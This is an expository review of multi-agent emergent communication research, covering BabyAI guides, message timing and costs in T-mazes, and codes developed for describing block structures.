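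An outside observer can sometimes infer the meaning of spatial messages from the listener's movements. Cope and McBurney study a grid where the listener can start anywhere and the observer sees the message and the moves, but not the start or the goal. If the listener on a 5 by 5 grid goes right, right and up to reach its goal by a shortest path, the goal can't be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. This leaves 12 possible cells, which further walks after the same message can narrow down. Their learning program identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly and placed another 12 within one step. The researchers assigned one fixed message to each goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a code that agents developed themselves, where one symbol might stand for a route or a whole region.

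## Messages sent during the walk: guides in BabyAI

A speaker that can send only one message, before the listener's first step, has to cover the whole walk in it, whereas a message sent at every step only has to cover the next move. Two experiments in BabyAI, from 2019 and 2020, examined the codes that develop when the speaker keeps sending messages during the walk. BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions in simplified English.

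### The BabyAI grid world

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure how many examples an agent needs to learn to follow instructions. Their agent moves among balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up or drop an object, open a door, or signal that it has finished. It sees a square of 7 by 7 cells in front of it, but not through walls or closed doors. Of the platform's 19 levels, the four most relevant here are each set in a single room of 6 by 6 cells.

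| Level | Task | Average length of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | Go to the only object in the room | 5.2 steps |
| GoToLocal | Go to a particular object among distractors | 5.0 steps |
| PickupLoc | Pick up a particular object | 6.1 steps |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 12.4 steps |

An agent that completes its task in n steps earns 1 − 0.9n/N, where N is the step limit, and an agent that fails earns nothing. With a limit of 64 steps, success after 8 steps earns 0.89 and success after 32 steps earns 0.55.

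An agent learning the easy-looking task PutNextLocal from reward needed between 2.2 and 2.7 million episodes to succeed 99% of the time. Later agents have done much better on the platform. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised success on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4% with small changes to the network. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter language model already trained on English completed 96.7% of a set of BabyAI tasks after reinforcement learning.

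### A speaker that does not know the goal

In Unger and Bruni's setup, the listener reads the instruction but sees only two cells, the one it occupies and the one in front of it. The speaker sees the whole grid but not the instruction. In GoToObj the speaker can still tell where the listener has to go, because the room holds only one object. The episode ends when the listener faces the right object or after 64 steps.

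Each message has eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible messages. The speaker sends one every n steps, and the listener can reread it until the next one arrives. In the experiments, n ranged from 1 to 64. At n = 64, the speaker sends a single message per episode.

Both agents learn by proximal policy optimization. Unger and Bruni avoided the straight-through estimator so that the listener could also be a person or a hand-written program. Instead, they rewarded the speaker with the prediction of the listener's critic. The value that the speaker learns to expect is

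Vₛ(Sᵢ) = Rᵢ₊₁ + γ Vᵣ(Sᵢ | mᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the situation in which the speaker sends message mᵢ, and Vᵣ(Sᵢ | mᵢ) is the listener's estimate of its future reward once it has the message. R is the immediate reward, which is normally zero. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the listener expects 0.8 after message A but only 0.5 after message B. The speaker then earns about 0.79 for A and 0.50 for B, and learns to prefer A without waiting for the episode to end.

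The equation contains no later estimate by the speaker, so each message is a separate one-step task, much like the bandit problem that Kajić and colleagues' speaker faced. The listener provides the connection to real success because its critic learns from the environment's reward.

This method rewards the speaker for raising the listener's estimate of its future reward, which is useful only if that estimate is accurate. Early in training, a message could earn reward just by making an untrained critic's estimate too high. The method also needs access to the listener's internal estimate, which REINFORCE doesn't. Unger and Bruni acknowledge this and point out that any actor-critic agent already produces such an estimate. A human listener would have to provide the feedback in some other way.

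### From single moves to search routes

To see how much the messages help, Unger and Bruni measured steps per episode instead of success rates, because even a listener without messages can eventually find the object in every episode. They compared their speaker-listener pairs with two listeners that received no messages, one of which saw everything the speaker sees. They call this one the Archimedean receiver, and it plays the same role as the perfect speaker in gComm.

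They used GoToObj and three environments of their own. In the first, the listener has to open a door to a second room. In the second, the door is locked and the listener must first fetch a key. The third adds a distractor to the locked version, so the speaker can't tell which of two objects is the goal.

In all four environments, pairs that communicated at every step learned almost as well as the Archimedean receiver. The benefit shrank as messages became less frequent, and results with a message every 8 steps were close to those with one message per episode.

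The channel was large enough for a single message to describe the whole route. In GoToObj the listener can start in 36 cells and face four ways, and the object can be in any of the other 35 cells. That makes 5,040 starting situations, far fewer than the 16.8 million possible messages. Unger and Bruni suspect that the listener's estimates become less accurate over long intervals, which would make the speaker's reward less reliable. Practice may also matter, because the researchers compared pairs after equal numbers of episodes. In a 20-step episode, a speaker that sends a message at every step gets feedback on 20 messages, while a speaker that sends only one gets feedback on one.

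The interval also changed what the messages meant. With a message at every step in GoToObj, the three most common messages worked as follows:

| Message | Listener's next move | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| ffffhhha | Always turns right | 11.7% |
| ffffffbb | Always steps forward | 9.1% |
| fffffbbb | Always steps forward | 8.5% |

Each of these messages can be read as a single action. The speaker used 495 different messages, but the listener never turned left after any of them and made three right turns instead. Its other moves were close to optimal. The two messages for "forward" may be synonyms or carry different information about where the object is. The researchers did not test whether the listener distinguished between them.

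When the speaker sent only one message per episode, the most common message was bbbbbbbb. After receiving it, the listener stepped forward whenever the cell ahead was empty and turned left whenever it faced a wall. This took it around the edge of the room, which contains 20 of the 36 cells. After another common message, eeeeeeee, the listener also turned left at walls but sometimes turned in open space.

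These messages start a search instead of naming a move, much as the speaker's symbols in Kajić and colleagues' study indicated a region. Unger and Bruni conclude that longer intervals between messages encourage more abstract meanings. However, their evidence comes from a few messages in the simplest environment, and they report that the codes in the other environments were hard to interpret.

The experiments also tested whether what agents learned in one environment helped in a harder one. Some agents moved from the unlocked-door environment to the locked-door one, and others from the locked-door environment to the version with a distractor. Most pairs that had trained with messages adapted in fewer episodes than listeners that had trained without them, and some adapted faster than the Archimedean receiver. This may be because a listener that already responds correctly to "turn right" and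 "forward" can keep doing so in a new room, although it still has to learn to use a key.

### A guide trained on demonstrations

Mul and colleagues also had the speaker send a message at every step, but trained the agents differently. Their speaker, the Guide, sends two symbols from a vocabulary of three, so it has nine possible messages. The listener, the Learner, uses these messages to help choose its moves. Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, a follow-up to this work, that the Guide receives the same observation and instruction as the Learner. The Guide has more training but no extra information about the grid.

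Training has three stages:

1. An expert agent learns the task by reinforcement learning and then produces demonstrations.
2. A Guide learns to imitate the expert. Its network turns the observation and instruction into one of the nine messages, and then has to predict the expert's next move from that message.
3. A new Learner joins the trained Guide and learns to imitate the same expert, using the Guide's messages as well as its own observations. The Guide's weights continue to change.

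The demonstrations label one move as correct at every step, which removes much of the difficulty of learning from a delayed reward. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator passes gradients through the messages. Only the expert learned from reward, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can develop such a code from reward alone.

BabyAI includes a hand-written bot that can produce demonstrations, but Mul and colleagues preferred experts trained by reinforcement learning, partly because Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had found them easier to imitate. On one simple level, an agent needed about 1,500 to 2,100 demonstrations from such an expert, compared with 8,400 to 12,400 from the bot. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues suggest this is because the expert and the learner have the same kind of network.

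The Learner improved much faster with a Guide than alone on all six levels that Mul and colleagues tried, including PutNextLocal, where it had to pick up and place objects. This shows that nine messages were enough to pass on much of what the Guide had learned. The comparison leaves out the Guide's own training, so the two agents may not have needed less training in total.

### Guidance on a new level

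The researchers then paired new Learners with Guides that had trained on a different level. On PickupLoc, Guides from GoToLocal and PutNextLocal helped almost as much as a Guide trained on PickupLoc. They also helped about as much as training the Learner on the other level first. This surprised the researchers, because a pre-trained Learner keeps everything it has learned, whereas a new one receives only the Guide's messages.

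Transfer worked less well on PutNextLocal. The Learner learned fastest with a Guide trained on that level. A Guide trained on PickupLoc also helped, but less than giving the Learner itself some practice on PickupLoc. A single Guide trained on GoToLocal, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal together helped as much on each level as a Guide trained on that level alone.

Mul and colleagues take these results as evidence that the messages convey skills that are useful on several levels. This makes sense if the messages are commands, because "turn left" is as useful for placing a box as for finding a ball. The experiment doesn't test zero-shot generalization, though, because the Guide continued to learn on the new level.

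The Learner came to depend less on the Guide during training. The causal influence of the messages on the Learner's next move tended to fall on every level except GoToObj, and it fell there too when the researchers included more training after the agents had mastered the task. The Learner sees everything the Guide sees, so in time it can make the same decisions itself. Unger and Bruni's listener can't do this because it never sees more than two cells.

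Kolb and colleagues let the Learner decide at each step whether to receive a message, with a small penalty for asking. In GoToObj it eventually chose about 80% of its moves without help. It soon stopped asking before steps forward, but continued to ask more often before turns. The researchers also forced the channel open or shut to see what difference the messages made. By the end of training, the Learner did as well without messages as with them, and in many runs it did better. The researchers suggest that messages confused a Learner that had become used to working alone.

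### Researchers send the messages

Mul and colleagues found that each message tended to go with a particular action. For example, the best Guide on PutNextLocal always picked up an object after producing the message w0 w0. To test whether a Learner would obey such messages, they chose the point in its training when the messages had the greatest causal influence and worked out which action usually followed each message. They then replaced the Guide's messages with their own.

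In GoToObj, sending the message for a turn four times made the Learner spin on the spot, which the researchers called a pirouette. Sending a sequence of three messages four times made it walk in a larger loop, which they called a waltz. Both dances also worked in GoToLocal.

For a more systematic test, the researchers sent the Learner 500 messages chosen at random from those strongly linked to an action. The Learner made the expected move 76% of the time in GoToObj and 72% in GoToLocal. A Learner that ignored the messages and chose among left turns, right turns and forward steps would have complied about 33% of the time, if the researchers asked for each move equally often. They ran the test at the point in training when the Learner was most responsive, so it may comply less often at other stages.

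A researcher who learns one pair's code can't expect it to work with another pair. In the driving task described earlier, Chauhan and Bera found that pairs trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time, but speakers paired with listeners from different training runs succeeded only 14.4% of the time. Relabelling the messages to make the codes match as closely as possible closed at most about a quarter of the gap.

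### Why frequent messages become commands

In both BabyAI experiments, messages sent at every step came to stand for single moves. Mul and colleagues' training method almost guarantees this. The Guide has to reproduce the expert's next move from one of nine messages, and an agent in BabyAI has only seven actions, so the Guide only needs a message that identifies the right action. Mul and colleagues say they want to weaken this link between messages and actions and encourage more general guidance.

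Chauhan and Bera offer a more general explanation for channels with limited capacity. They prove that the best message depends on how much better or worse each action would be for the listener, not on everything the speaker observes. In their tests, codes that tried to reproduce the state of the environment lost 47% of the value of communication compared with the best code of the same capacity. This explanation fits the nine-message channel, but it fits Unger and Bruni's result less well, because their speaker had enough messages to describe both the object's position and the next move. Describing the position would have added little reward in their task, since the listener received a new message at every step.

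Research on how people give advice points to the same role for frequency. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which tell the listener how valuable a feature is. If the listener will make H choices after hearing one message, they define the message's usefulness as

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

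where U_present is the reward expected from the current choice, and U_future is the average reward expected from later choices in situations the speaker can't yet see. At H = 1 only the current choice counts. At H = 4 it has a weight of just 25%, so general information becomes more useful. In the simulations reported in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), speakers that could use either form used only descriptions once H was greater than 2.

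Sumers and colleagues also asked people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. Participants could instruct a tourist to pick a particular mushroom, such as a spotted red one, or describe the value of a feature, such as being blue. The researchers analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants. Participants favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to other patches alone.

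A speaker that sends a message at every step resembles the adviser with H = 1. But longer intervals between messages in BabyAI produced search routes rather than descriptions. In Sumers and colleagues' model, the listener already understands the words and can work out which mushroom to choose. A BabyAI listener would have to learn both what a description means and how to plan a route from it. Kolb and colleagues suggest giving the Guide a bird's-eye view and the Learner a memory for past messages, so that one message could guide several steps.

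### Is a code of commands about the world?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about simple signals. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, recounts that Lewis distinguished signals *that* something is the case from signals *to* do something. For Lewis, a signal is a command if the speaker decides what to do and the listener just does it, and a report if the speaker passes on what it sees and leaves the decision to the listener. The simplest signalling games lack this distinction, and Huttegger describes each signal in them as referring to both a state of the world and the right response to it.

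By this account, even "turn left" is partly about the world. The Guide's messages matched both the target's position and the listener's moves, so it is unclear what they refer to. Huttegger describes a similar problem with ground squirrels, which seem to have different alarm calls for aerial and ground predators. But they sometimes use the aerial call for a ground predator that is close, and the ground call for an aerial predator that is far away. The calls may therefore have more to do with how quickly the listener must react than with the kind of predator.

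Chen's *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (2025) describes a test that Kevin Zollman proposed in 2011. Under this test, a message is a command if it gives complete information about the act but not about the state, and a report if it does the reverse. The common messages in Unger and Bruni's step-by-step code behave like commands. After the message ffffffbb, the listener always stepped forward, but the object had at most a 13% probability of being in any one position relative to the listener.

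The search messages are harder to classify. The message bbbbbbbb doesn't determine the next move, because the listener must also check for a wall ahead. In Chen's model, a message counts as a report if the listener must combine it with its own observations. But this message doesn't identify the object's position either. It works more like a rule for searching, which neither category describes well.

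In both experiments, the listener reads the instruction, so the messages can guide it to a green ball without any symbol for "green" or "ball". In referential games, such attributes are often all there is to communicate.

One way to test whether a code describes the world is to give its messages to a listener with a different goal. "The object is two cells ahead" would help a listener that had to avoid the object, but "step forward" would send it towards the object. Unger and Bruni's version with a distractor, designed to encourage fuller descriptions of the grid, comes close to such a test because the speaker doesn't know which object the listener wants. But commands could still work there, since the speaker could direct the listener to one object and then, if the episode continued, to the other. Unger and Bruni did not analyse the messages in this environment, so it is unclear whether the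 speaker described the objects or just gave directions to them.

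## When asking for a message costs a move

Agents have no reason to send fewer messages when messaging has no downside. Kolb and colleagues discouraged unnecessary requests by giving their Learner a small penalty for each request. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compares penalties on messages with a drawback built into the task, where the listener has to stand still for one step to receive a message.

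### A maze with four goals

Their main maze fits on a 7-by-7 grid and has three T-junctions. The listener starts in the middle of the bottom row and walks up a corridor to the first junction. It turns left or right there, then turns again at a second junction to reach one of the four corners. The goal is in a randomly chosen corner. Each corner is nine moves from the start, three for each stretch of corridor.

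The speaker sees the whole maze, including the goal and the listener. The speaker has five symbols, 0 to 4, and 0 counts as silence. The listener can stay still or step in four directions relative to the way it is facing. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the goal within 100 steps. They learn separately by a form of Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers varied what the listener can use besides the message. A listener without sight observes only the message, while one with partial sight also sees the three cells in front of it, so it can tell a corridor from a junction. In some conditions the agents have a memory of the episode so far, while in the others they act only on their current observation.

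In Kalinowska and colleagues' earlier paper, *Towards Situated Communication in Multi-Step Interactions* (2022), listeners with neither messages nor sight could not solve the task. Listeners with sight but no memory, also without messages, succeeded about 25% of the time, as a listener would if it always turned the same way and ended up in the same corner.

Listeners with both sight and memory reached the goal reliably because they could search one corner after another. A perfect search finds the goal after 9, 15, 27 or 33 steps. Efficiency is nine divided by the number of steps taken, so a perfect search would average 0.55. The best pairs without messages scored about 0.45. Route length is therefore more informative than success rate for these listeners, as it is for Unger and Bruni's.

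### Three ways to price a message

| Regime | When the listener receives a symbol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | At every step | None |
| Penalty per message | At every step | The speaker loses a fixed or rising amount for each symbol other than 0 |
| Asking | Only after standing still for a step | The listener loses a move |

The fixed penalties were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The rising penalties started at zero so that agents could develop a code before the penalty grew. In the more gradual version, the penalty rose by 0.01 at each stage. Agents moved to the next stage when their success rate passed a threshold between 92% and 97%, or after 15 million training steps if it never did.

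In the third regime, the listener chooses at each step between moving and asking. If it asks, it sees the speaker's symbol at the next step. Kalinowska and colleagues call this situated communication because communicating takes time that could be used for other actions.

In a referential game, asking for a message doesn't use up a move, because the listener makes only one choice and has nothing else to do while listening. A designer could still penalize the speaker for each symbol. But to make the listener choose between asking and acting, the designer would have to add more steps and a reason to hurry, and the game would no longer have a single choice.

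With a discount factor of 0.99, one step of delay lowers the value of a success by 1%, so asking reduces the reward about as much as the smallest fixed penalty does. But the two have very different effects early in training. An untrained speaker that picks symbols at random sends about 80 non-zero symbols in a failed episode of 100 steps. With a penalty of 0.05 per symbol, it loses 4, while a success is worth only 1. A listener that stands still too often in a failed episode loses nothing, because there was no reward to delay.

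### How often the agents communicated

When asking for a message didn't use up a move, speakers sent a non-zero symbol at every step. All pairs in the T-maze learned to reach the goal, and the best took the shortest route. Without memory, the symbols worked as commands for the next move. If the listener could see, the same symbol could mean "straight on" in a corridor and "right" at a junction. Speakers with memory sometimes announced a turn in advance by repeating one symbol for the first four steps.

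Fixed penalties stopped many pairs from developing a code, and very few learned to solve the task reliably. Speakers sent few non-zero symbols at the start of training, which left the listener little to learn from. A later result from Chauhan and Bera supports the idea that the start of training is the worst time to discourage messages. Their agents, which controlled robot arms, had trouble finding a code but could use one well enough once they had it. They succeeded 56% of the time with a learned code, but 86% when the listener started with weights from training with a hand-written speaker.

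Rising penalties solved this problem. Pairs learned about as reliably as when messages carried no penalty, but they also sent almost as many messages. Once they had a code that worked, they hardly changed it, even as the penalty grew.

This may be because neither agent could easily shorten the code alone. Suppose the speaker starts sending 0 instead of its usual symbol for "straight on". The listener hasn't yet learned what to do after a 0, so the pair fails more often and the speaker has reason to go back to the old symbol. If both agents adapted, they could greatly reduce the penalty for sending symbols, because it would apply only to the two turns, even if the listener had no sight.

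Listeners that had to stand still learned to ask close to the minimum number of times.

| Listener without memory | Fewest requests needed | Requests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sight | 2 | 2.06 |
| No sight | 9 | 9.76 |

The earlier paper gives these averages alongside results for its best pairs, so a typical pair may have asked more often.

The result for listeners with sight is more impressive, because they could have asked anywhere but asked mostly at the junctions, where they had two ways to go. A typical successful episode took nine moves and two requests, for a total of 11 steps.

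A listener with neither sight nor memory has no such choice. Without a message, it always observes the same thing, so its learned policy always responds the same way. If that response were a move, it would never ask, so it has to ask before every move. A figure close to nine therefore mainly shows that the pair solved the task.

Listeners asked for messages often early in training and less later, which gave the agents time to develop a code. The best pairs that had to give up a move to ask even found the shortest route sooner than the best pairs that didn't.

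Listeners with memory could have used a single request, since four non-zero symbols are enough to name four corners, but they still asked at the junctions. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest that a message is easier to learn when the listener can act on it immediately. The weak incentive may also have contributed, because dropping the second request would have made a success worth only 1% more.

The researchers conclude that losing time encourages short communication better than a penalty on messages does. But their two regimes also differ in which agent decides whether to communicate and takes the loss. With a penalty, the speaker decides whether to send each message and is penalized for each one it sends. When asking uses up a move, the listener decides whether to ask and loses the move, so it can stop asking in corridors without any change by the speaker.

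Separating these explanations would require a listener that receives a penalty for each request but doesn't lose a step. Kolb and colleagues' Learner comes close, and it learned to ask less. This suggests that letting the listener decide may matter more than the kind of penalty. However, its Guide had already learned a code, so the penalty couldn't prevent one from developing.

### One message at the start or a new one at every step

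Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues also tested whether the speaker could say everything at the start, and they report the test in *Communication Emergence in a Goal-Oriented Environment* and the longer paper. Messages did not use up a move, and the agents had memory. In one condition, the speaker sent a new symbol at every step. In the other, it composed a message of one, two or three symbols at the start, and the listener saw that message throughout the episode.

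Listeners that could not see failed with the opening message. They would have had to make nine moves in sequence while counting their steps. In Kajić and colleagues' experiment, where one symbol could stand for a whole route, the listener had an easier task because it always observed its own position.

Listeners with sight reached the goal in both conditions. When the speaker sent only an opening symbol, even the best pairs took 12 steps, compared with nine when the speaker sent a symbol at every step. The opening symbol indicated which way to turn at the first junction, but not at the second.

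That explains the figure of 12, which is the average of two cases. A listener that knows the correct side but has to guess the corner takes nine steps if it guesses right and 15 if it guesses wrong, because it then has to walk back to the junction and on to the other corner.

The channel was large enough, since five possible messages could name four corners. But the agents had little to gain by completing the code, because knowing the second turn would have raised their expected return by only about 3%. When the speaker could send three opening symbols, the best pair developed a separate message for each corner, but learning was slow, and the average pair still did worse than with a new symbol at every step.

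### Larger mazes

Kalinowska and colleagues repeated the comparison of costs in two other mazes, using only agents with memory and partial sight. One maze had five dead ends as possible goals, and the other had four rooms with 32 possible goals. In the first, the listener had to turn at the first junction to reach four of the five goals, so a habit of walking straight on no longer worked. In both mazes, listeners that had to stand still to get a message reached the goal reliably and used the fewest messages. In some mazes they took slightly longer routes than listeners in the other regimes.

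Each maze had a fixed layout and starting point, and the agents practised with every goal, so the experiments don't show whether a listener could interpret a message about a new goal. The agents also have little reason to combine symbols in the T-maze, since there are as many non-zero symbols as goals.

### Learned timing in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of when to communicate mostly use real-valued messages or human language instead of a discrete code that agents develop themselves. In some of them, agents communicate mostly in the same kinds of places as in the T-maze.

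In *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model searches a simulated building for a particular object, such as one of several laptops. At each step it can either move or ask a question in English, so here too a question takes the place of a move. Questions also lower the model's score. A successful episode scores exp(−Σw), where w is the penalty for each question asked, ranging from 0.103 for confirming an object to 0.240 for asking about the route. Two route questions reduce the score for a success from 1 to 0.62.

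The model asked route questions mainly at junctions, in long corridors and at dead ends, and only 7% of them inside closed rooms. The researchers also tested an older navigation system, GTA, with and without telling it the costs. When told, GTA asked 3.44 questions per episode instead of 8.25, while its success rate fell only from 26.7% to 26.0%, so most of the extra questions had evidently been of little use. These models followed prompts and did not learn from the cost, so the results don't show that the cost would have the same effect in training.

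*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains agents by reinforcement learning. Agents can ask a set number of questions without penalty and are penalized only for questions beyond that. Agents with a larger allowance succeeded more often but also asked more questions. Like the rising penalty, an allowance lets agents practice early in training, although these agents already know a language.

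In other tasks, every agent moves and sends messages. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained predators to find prey on a grid. At each step, each predator chose whether to transmit a message over a simulated radio channel. Transmitting carried no penalty, but simultaneous transmissions could interfere, so an unnecessary message could block a useful one. The trained agents transmitted most often at the start and around the time one of them found the prey. They did about as well as agents trained by another method that always transmitted, while transmitting about 35% less often.

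The maze explorers in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* communicated mostly at central hubs and deep inside dead ends, where a message could save a partner from a wasted trip. Cutting the channel from 128 to 4 bits per step lowered their success rate from 73.5% to 64.4%, while the rate for agents that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%. Choosing what to send and when seems to matter most when the channel is narrow, but the comparison doesn't show how much each choice contributes.

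Researchers disagree about how agents should decide when to communicate. In the earlier system IC3Net, each agent has a gate, trained with REINFORCE, that controls whether it sends a message. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces the gate with a fixed rule that two agents communicate only if their beliefs about the world differ by more than a threshold. On a 10 by 10 grid, agents succeeded 88.6% of the time with the gate and at most 87.4% with the rule. On a 20 by 20 grid, they succeeded 31% of the time with the gate and 42% with the rule at the best of four thresholds. But the rule has to compare both agents' private beliefs, which neither agent could do without already exchanging information.

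A clear pattern in when agents send messages doesn't show that the messages help. Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026), in *Early to Share, Late to Save*, gave two agents in photographed buildings a limited number of messages per episode. With three messages each, the agents sent nearly all of them in the first three steps, and tended to send when they were more confident about their next move. But in unfamiliar buildings, the main agent succeeded 8.9% of the time with messages and 8.7% without.

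The training labels may explain part of this. They marked the steps at which an agent would choose the wrong move and its partner would choose the right one, but they trained the mistaken agent to send a message. In the T-maze, the agent that needed information asked for it, and the agent that had it replied.

Requiring an agent to give up a full move for a message may also be unrealistically strict. In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026), an agent that sends a message can't start a new physical action in the same step, though its partner can still act. The paper also estimates the total time from the durations of the messages and movements, because a short message takes a real robot much less time than handling an object. A robot that could listen while walking would have even less reason to limit its questions to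 junctions.

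## Building a block structure from a description

The mazes in Kalinowska and colleagues' experiments had at most 32 possible goals, so the speaker had little to describe. *Learning to Communicate and Solve Visual Blocks-World Tasks* (Zhang, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) used a task with hundreds of thousands of possible goals. The speaker sees a picture of stacked blocks and sends a single message of 15 symbols from a vocabulary of 10. The listener never sees the picture and has to build the same structure on an empty grid.

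### From a picture to a sequence of placements

The grid has 10 columns and 10 rows, and the blocks are small (1 by 1), medium (2 by 2) or large (3 by 3). A program generates the targets at random from a grammar, a set of rules for combining blocks into stacks. The rules don't allow overhangs or a larger block on top of a smaller one. They permit 318,660 different structures, the largest of which has 40 small blocks in four towers of ten.

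The listener has 30 placement actions, one for each combination of block size and column, and a stop action. A block falls until it lands on the floor or on another block. Before each action, the listener sees the whole message and what it has built so far. The episode ends when the listener stops or places a block that isn't part of the target.

One example target has five blocks in two stacks. With the columns numbered from 0, the left stack has two medium blocks in columns 1 and 2, and a small block on top in column 2. The right stack has a large block in columns 5 to 7 and a medium block on top in columns 6 and 7. The example message for this picture is *fhjiaecigdhdfji*, and the listener responds as follows:

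1. It places a large block at column 5, which falls to the floor.
2. It places a medium block at column 6, which lands on the large one.
3. It places a medium block at column 1, which falls to the floor.
4. It places another medium block at column 1, which lands on the previous one.

In the published example the listener then stops, one small block short of the target.

A code with a separate name for each of the 30 placements would need two symbols per block, so a message could describe at most seven blocks. To describe larger structures, the speaker has to encode whole stacks or other groups of blocks. The channel has enough capacity for this, since six symbols would be enough to give every possible structure its own message.

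People also start to describe groups of blocks with practice. McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, asked 49 pairs of participants to rebuild scenes from written instructions. Each scene had two towers of four blocks, and the same three towers recurred over 12 rounds. The instructions became shorter, and participants referred less often to single blocks and more often to whole towers, with phrases such as "C shape". In the researchers' model, the speaker weighs the benefit of a shorter message against the risk that its partner won't understand the new phrase.

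### Many correct orders

The listener has to build each stack from the bottom up but can switch between stacks at any time, so it can build the five-block example in 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 different orders. The number of orders grows quickly with the size of the structure. Four towers of five small blocks each can be built in 20!/(5!)⁴ orders, or about 11.7 billion.

In the construction task, several actions can be correct at once, and the correct actions for the same message change as the structure grows. At the start of the example, the listener can correctly place either a medium block at column 1 or a large one at column 5. A medium block placed at column 6 would fall to the floor and end the episode, but that placement becomes correct once the large block is in place. A referential game can't reproduce this, because the listener makes one choice and only one candidate is correct.

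### Three training signals

Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of agents in three ways:

- Imitation: the listener learns to reproduce one fixed order, with the stacks from left to right and each stack from the bottom up. For the example target, this ignores nine of the ten correct orders.
- Immediate reward: the listener chooses its own actions and earns 1 for each block that belongs to the target and −1 for a block that doesn't. Training scores each action separately, as in a contextual bandit.
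- Delayed reward: the rewards are the same, but the listener receives only their total, at the end of the episode. It learns by REINFORCE.

Suppose the listener places three correct blocks and then a wrong one. With immediate reward, the three correct actions become more probable and the mistake becomes less probable. With delayed reward, all four actions are credited with the same total, 3 − 1 = 2, apart from a slight discount for the earlier ones. If the average total per episode has been 1, all four become more probable, including the mistake, and if it has been 3, all four become less probable, including the correct placements. The listener needs many episodes for these errors to average out, but it still learns more from the total than it would from a single point for a finished structure.

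Immediate reward also removes the need to plan. Because the targets have no overhangs, a correctly placed block never gets in the way of another, so the listener can do well by choosing any block that is correct now.

The three signals score the listener's actions differently, but with all of them, gradients flow from the listener back to the speaker through the message, as in straight-through training. So even the delayed-reward experiment doesn't show that a speaker could learn to describe structures from reward alone.

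### Structures larger than any in training

The researchers set a boundary of 15 or 25 blocks and trained the agents only on structures with fewer blocks, excluding multiples of five. With the boundary at 15, for example, the agents never trained on structures with 5 or 10 blocks, or with 15 or more. The researchers ran each training method five times at each boundary.

Up to the boundary, the pairs completed nearly all the structures, including sizes left out of training. This is a fairly easy test because the training data covered a large share of the possible structures. The data included up to 10,000 structures of each size, and only about 12,000 eight-block structures exist. A ten-block target also usually differs from some nine-block structure by a single block.

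On targets with more blocks than the boundary, the three signals led to similar rates of full completion, but pairs trained with immediate reward usually placed more blocks before their first mistake. Zhang and colleagues measured this as partial completion, the share of the target's blocks placed before the first mistake. They compared it with the score of a pair that could communicate about only as many blocks as the boundary. With a boundary of 25 and a target of 30 blocks, that score would be 25/30, or 83%. The best immediate-reward pair exceeded this benchmark at both boundaries, while pairs trained by imitation exceeded it only at 25.

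The researchers attribute this advantage to the freedom to choose an order. Suppose the message leaves the listener unsure where the small block in the example goes. A listener trained by imitation has to place it third, and a wrong guess ends the episode with two of the five blocks in place, or 40%. A listener that has learned other orders can place the other four blocks first and reach 80%. Neither listener completes the structure, which may be why the difference appears mainly in partial completion.

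The listeners' action probabilities support this explanation. On targets of 30 blocks, the listener trained by imitation assigned nearly all the probability to one action throughout. The listener trained with immediate reward assigned its most probable action less than half at first, and more as the structure grew. When the researchers sampled actions from these probabilities, partial completion dropped only modestly, so many of the alternatives must have been correct. Listeners trained with delayed reward were similarly flexible but performed less well, which the researchers attribute to the harder learning problem.

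Zhang and colleagues also trained a single agent that could see the target and build it. On structures beyond the boundary, it did better overall than the pairs, especially on the largest ones. With a boundary of 25, the best single agents trained with either kind of reward did very well on larger structures. The pairs' main difficulty therefore seems to be communicating about a large structure rather than building it. The channel has enough capacity, with far more possible messages than structures, so this difficulty comes from what the agents learned to encode and interpret.

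A speaker that gives commands one at a time doesn't have to describe the whole structure. In *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (Barde, Karch and colleagues, 2021), the speaker sends a message at every step to a listener that receives no reward. The speaker first sends random messages to learn how the listener responds, then searches for messages that will lead the listener to the goal. The listener learns to repeat what it did under this guidance. Pairs trained only to put one block in a given place succeeded 96% of the time at that task, and 85% of the time at arranging six blocks into shapes they had never practised. As with the Guides in BabyAI, commands for single actions carried over to a new task. But the speaker plans ahead using the rules of the grid, so the transfer depends on its planning as well as on the code.

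### Frequent sequences of symbols

To compare the three codes, Zhang and colleagues counted every sequence of two to five consecutive symbols in the messages. In all three, the most common sequences appeared far more often than they would in random strings. On a plot of frequency against rank with logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. This pattern, a power law, resembles Zipf's law for words in human languages, where a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank.

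Delayed reward led to the most repetition. Its top sequences were 10 to 100 times as frequent as those of the imitation code at boundaries of both 15 and 25. The difference from the immediate-reward code was that large only at 25.

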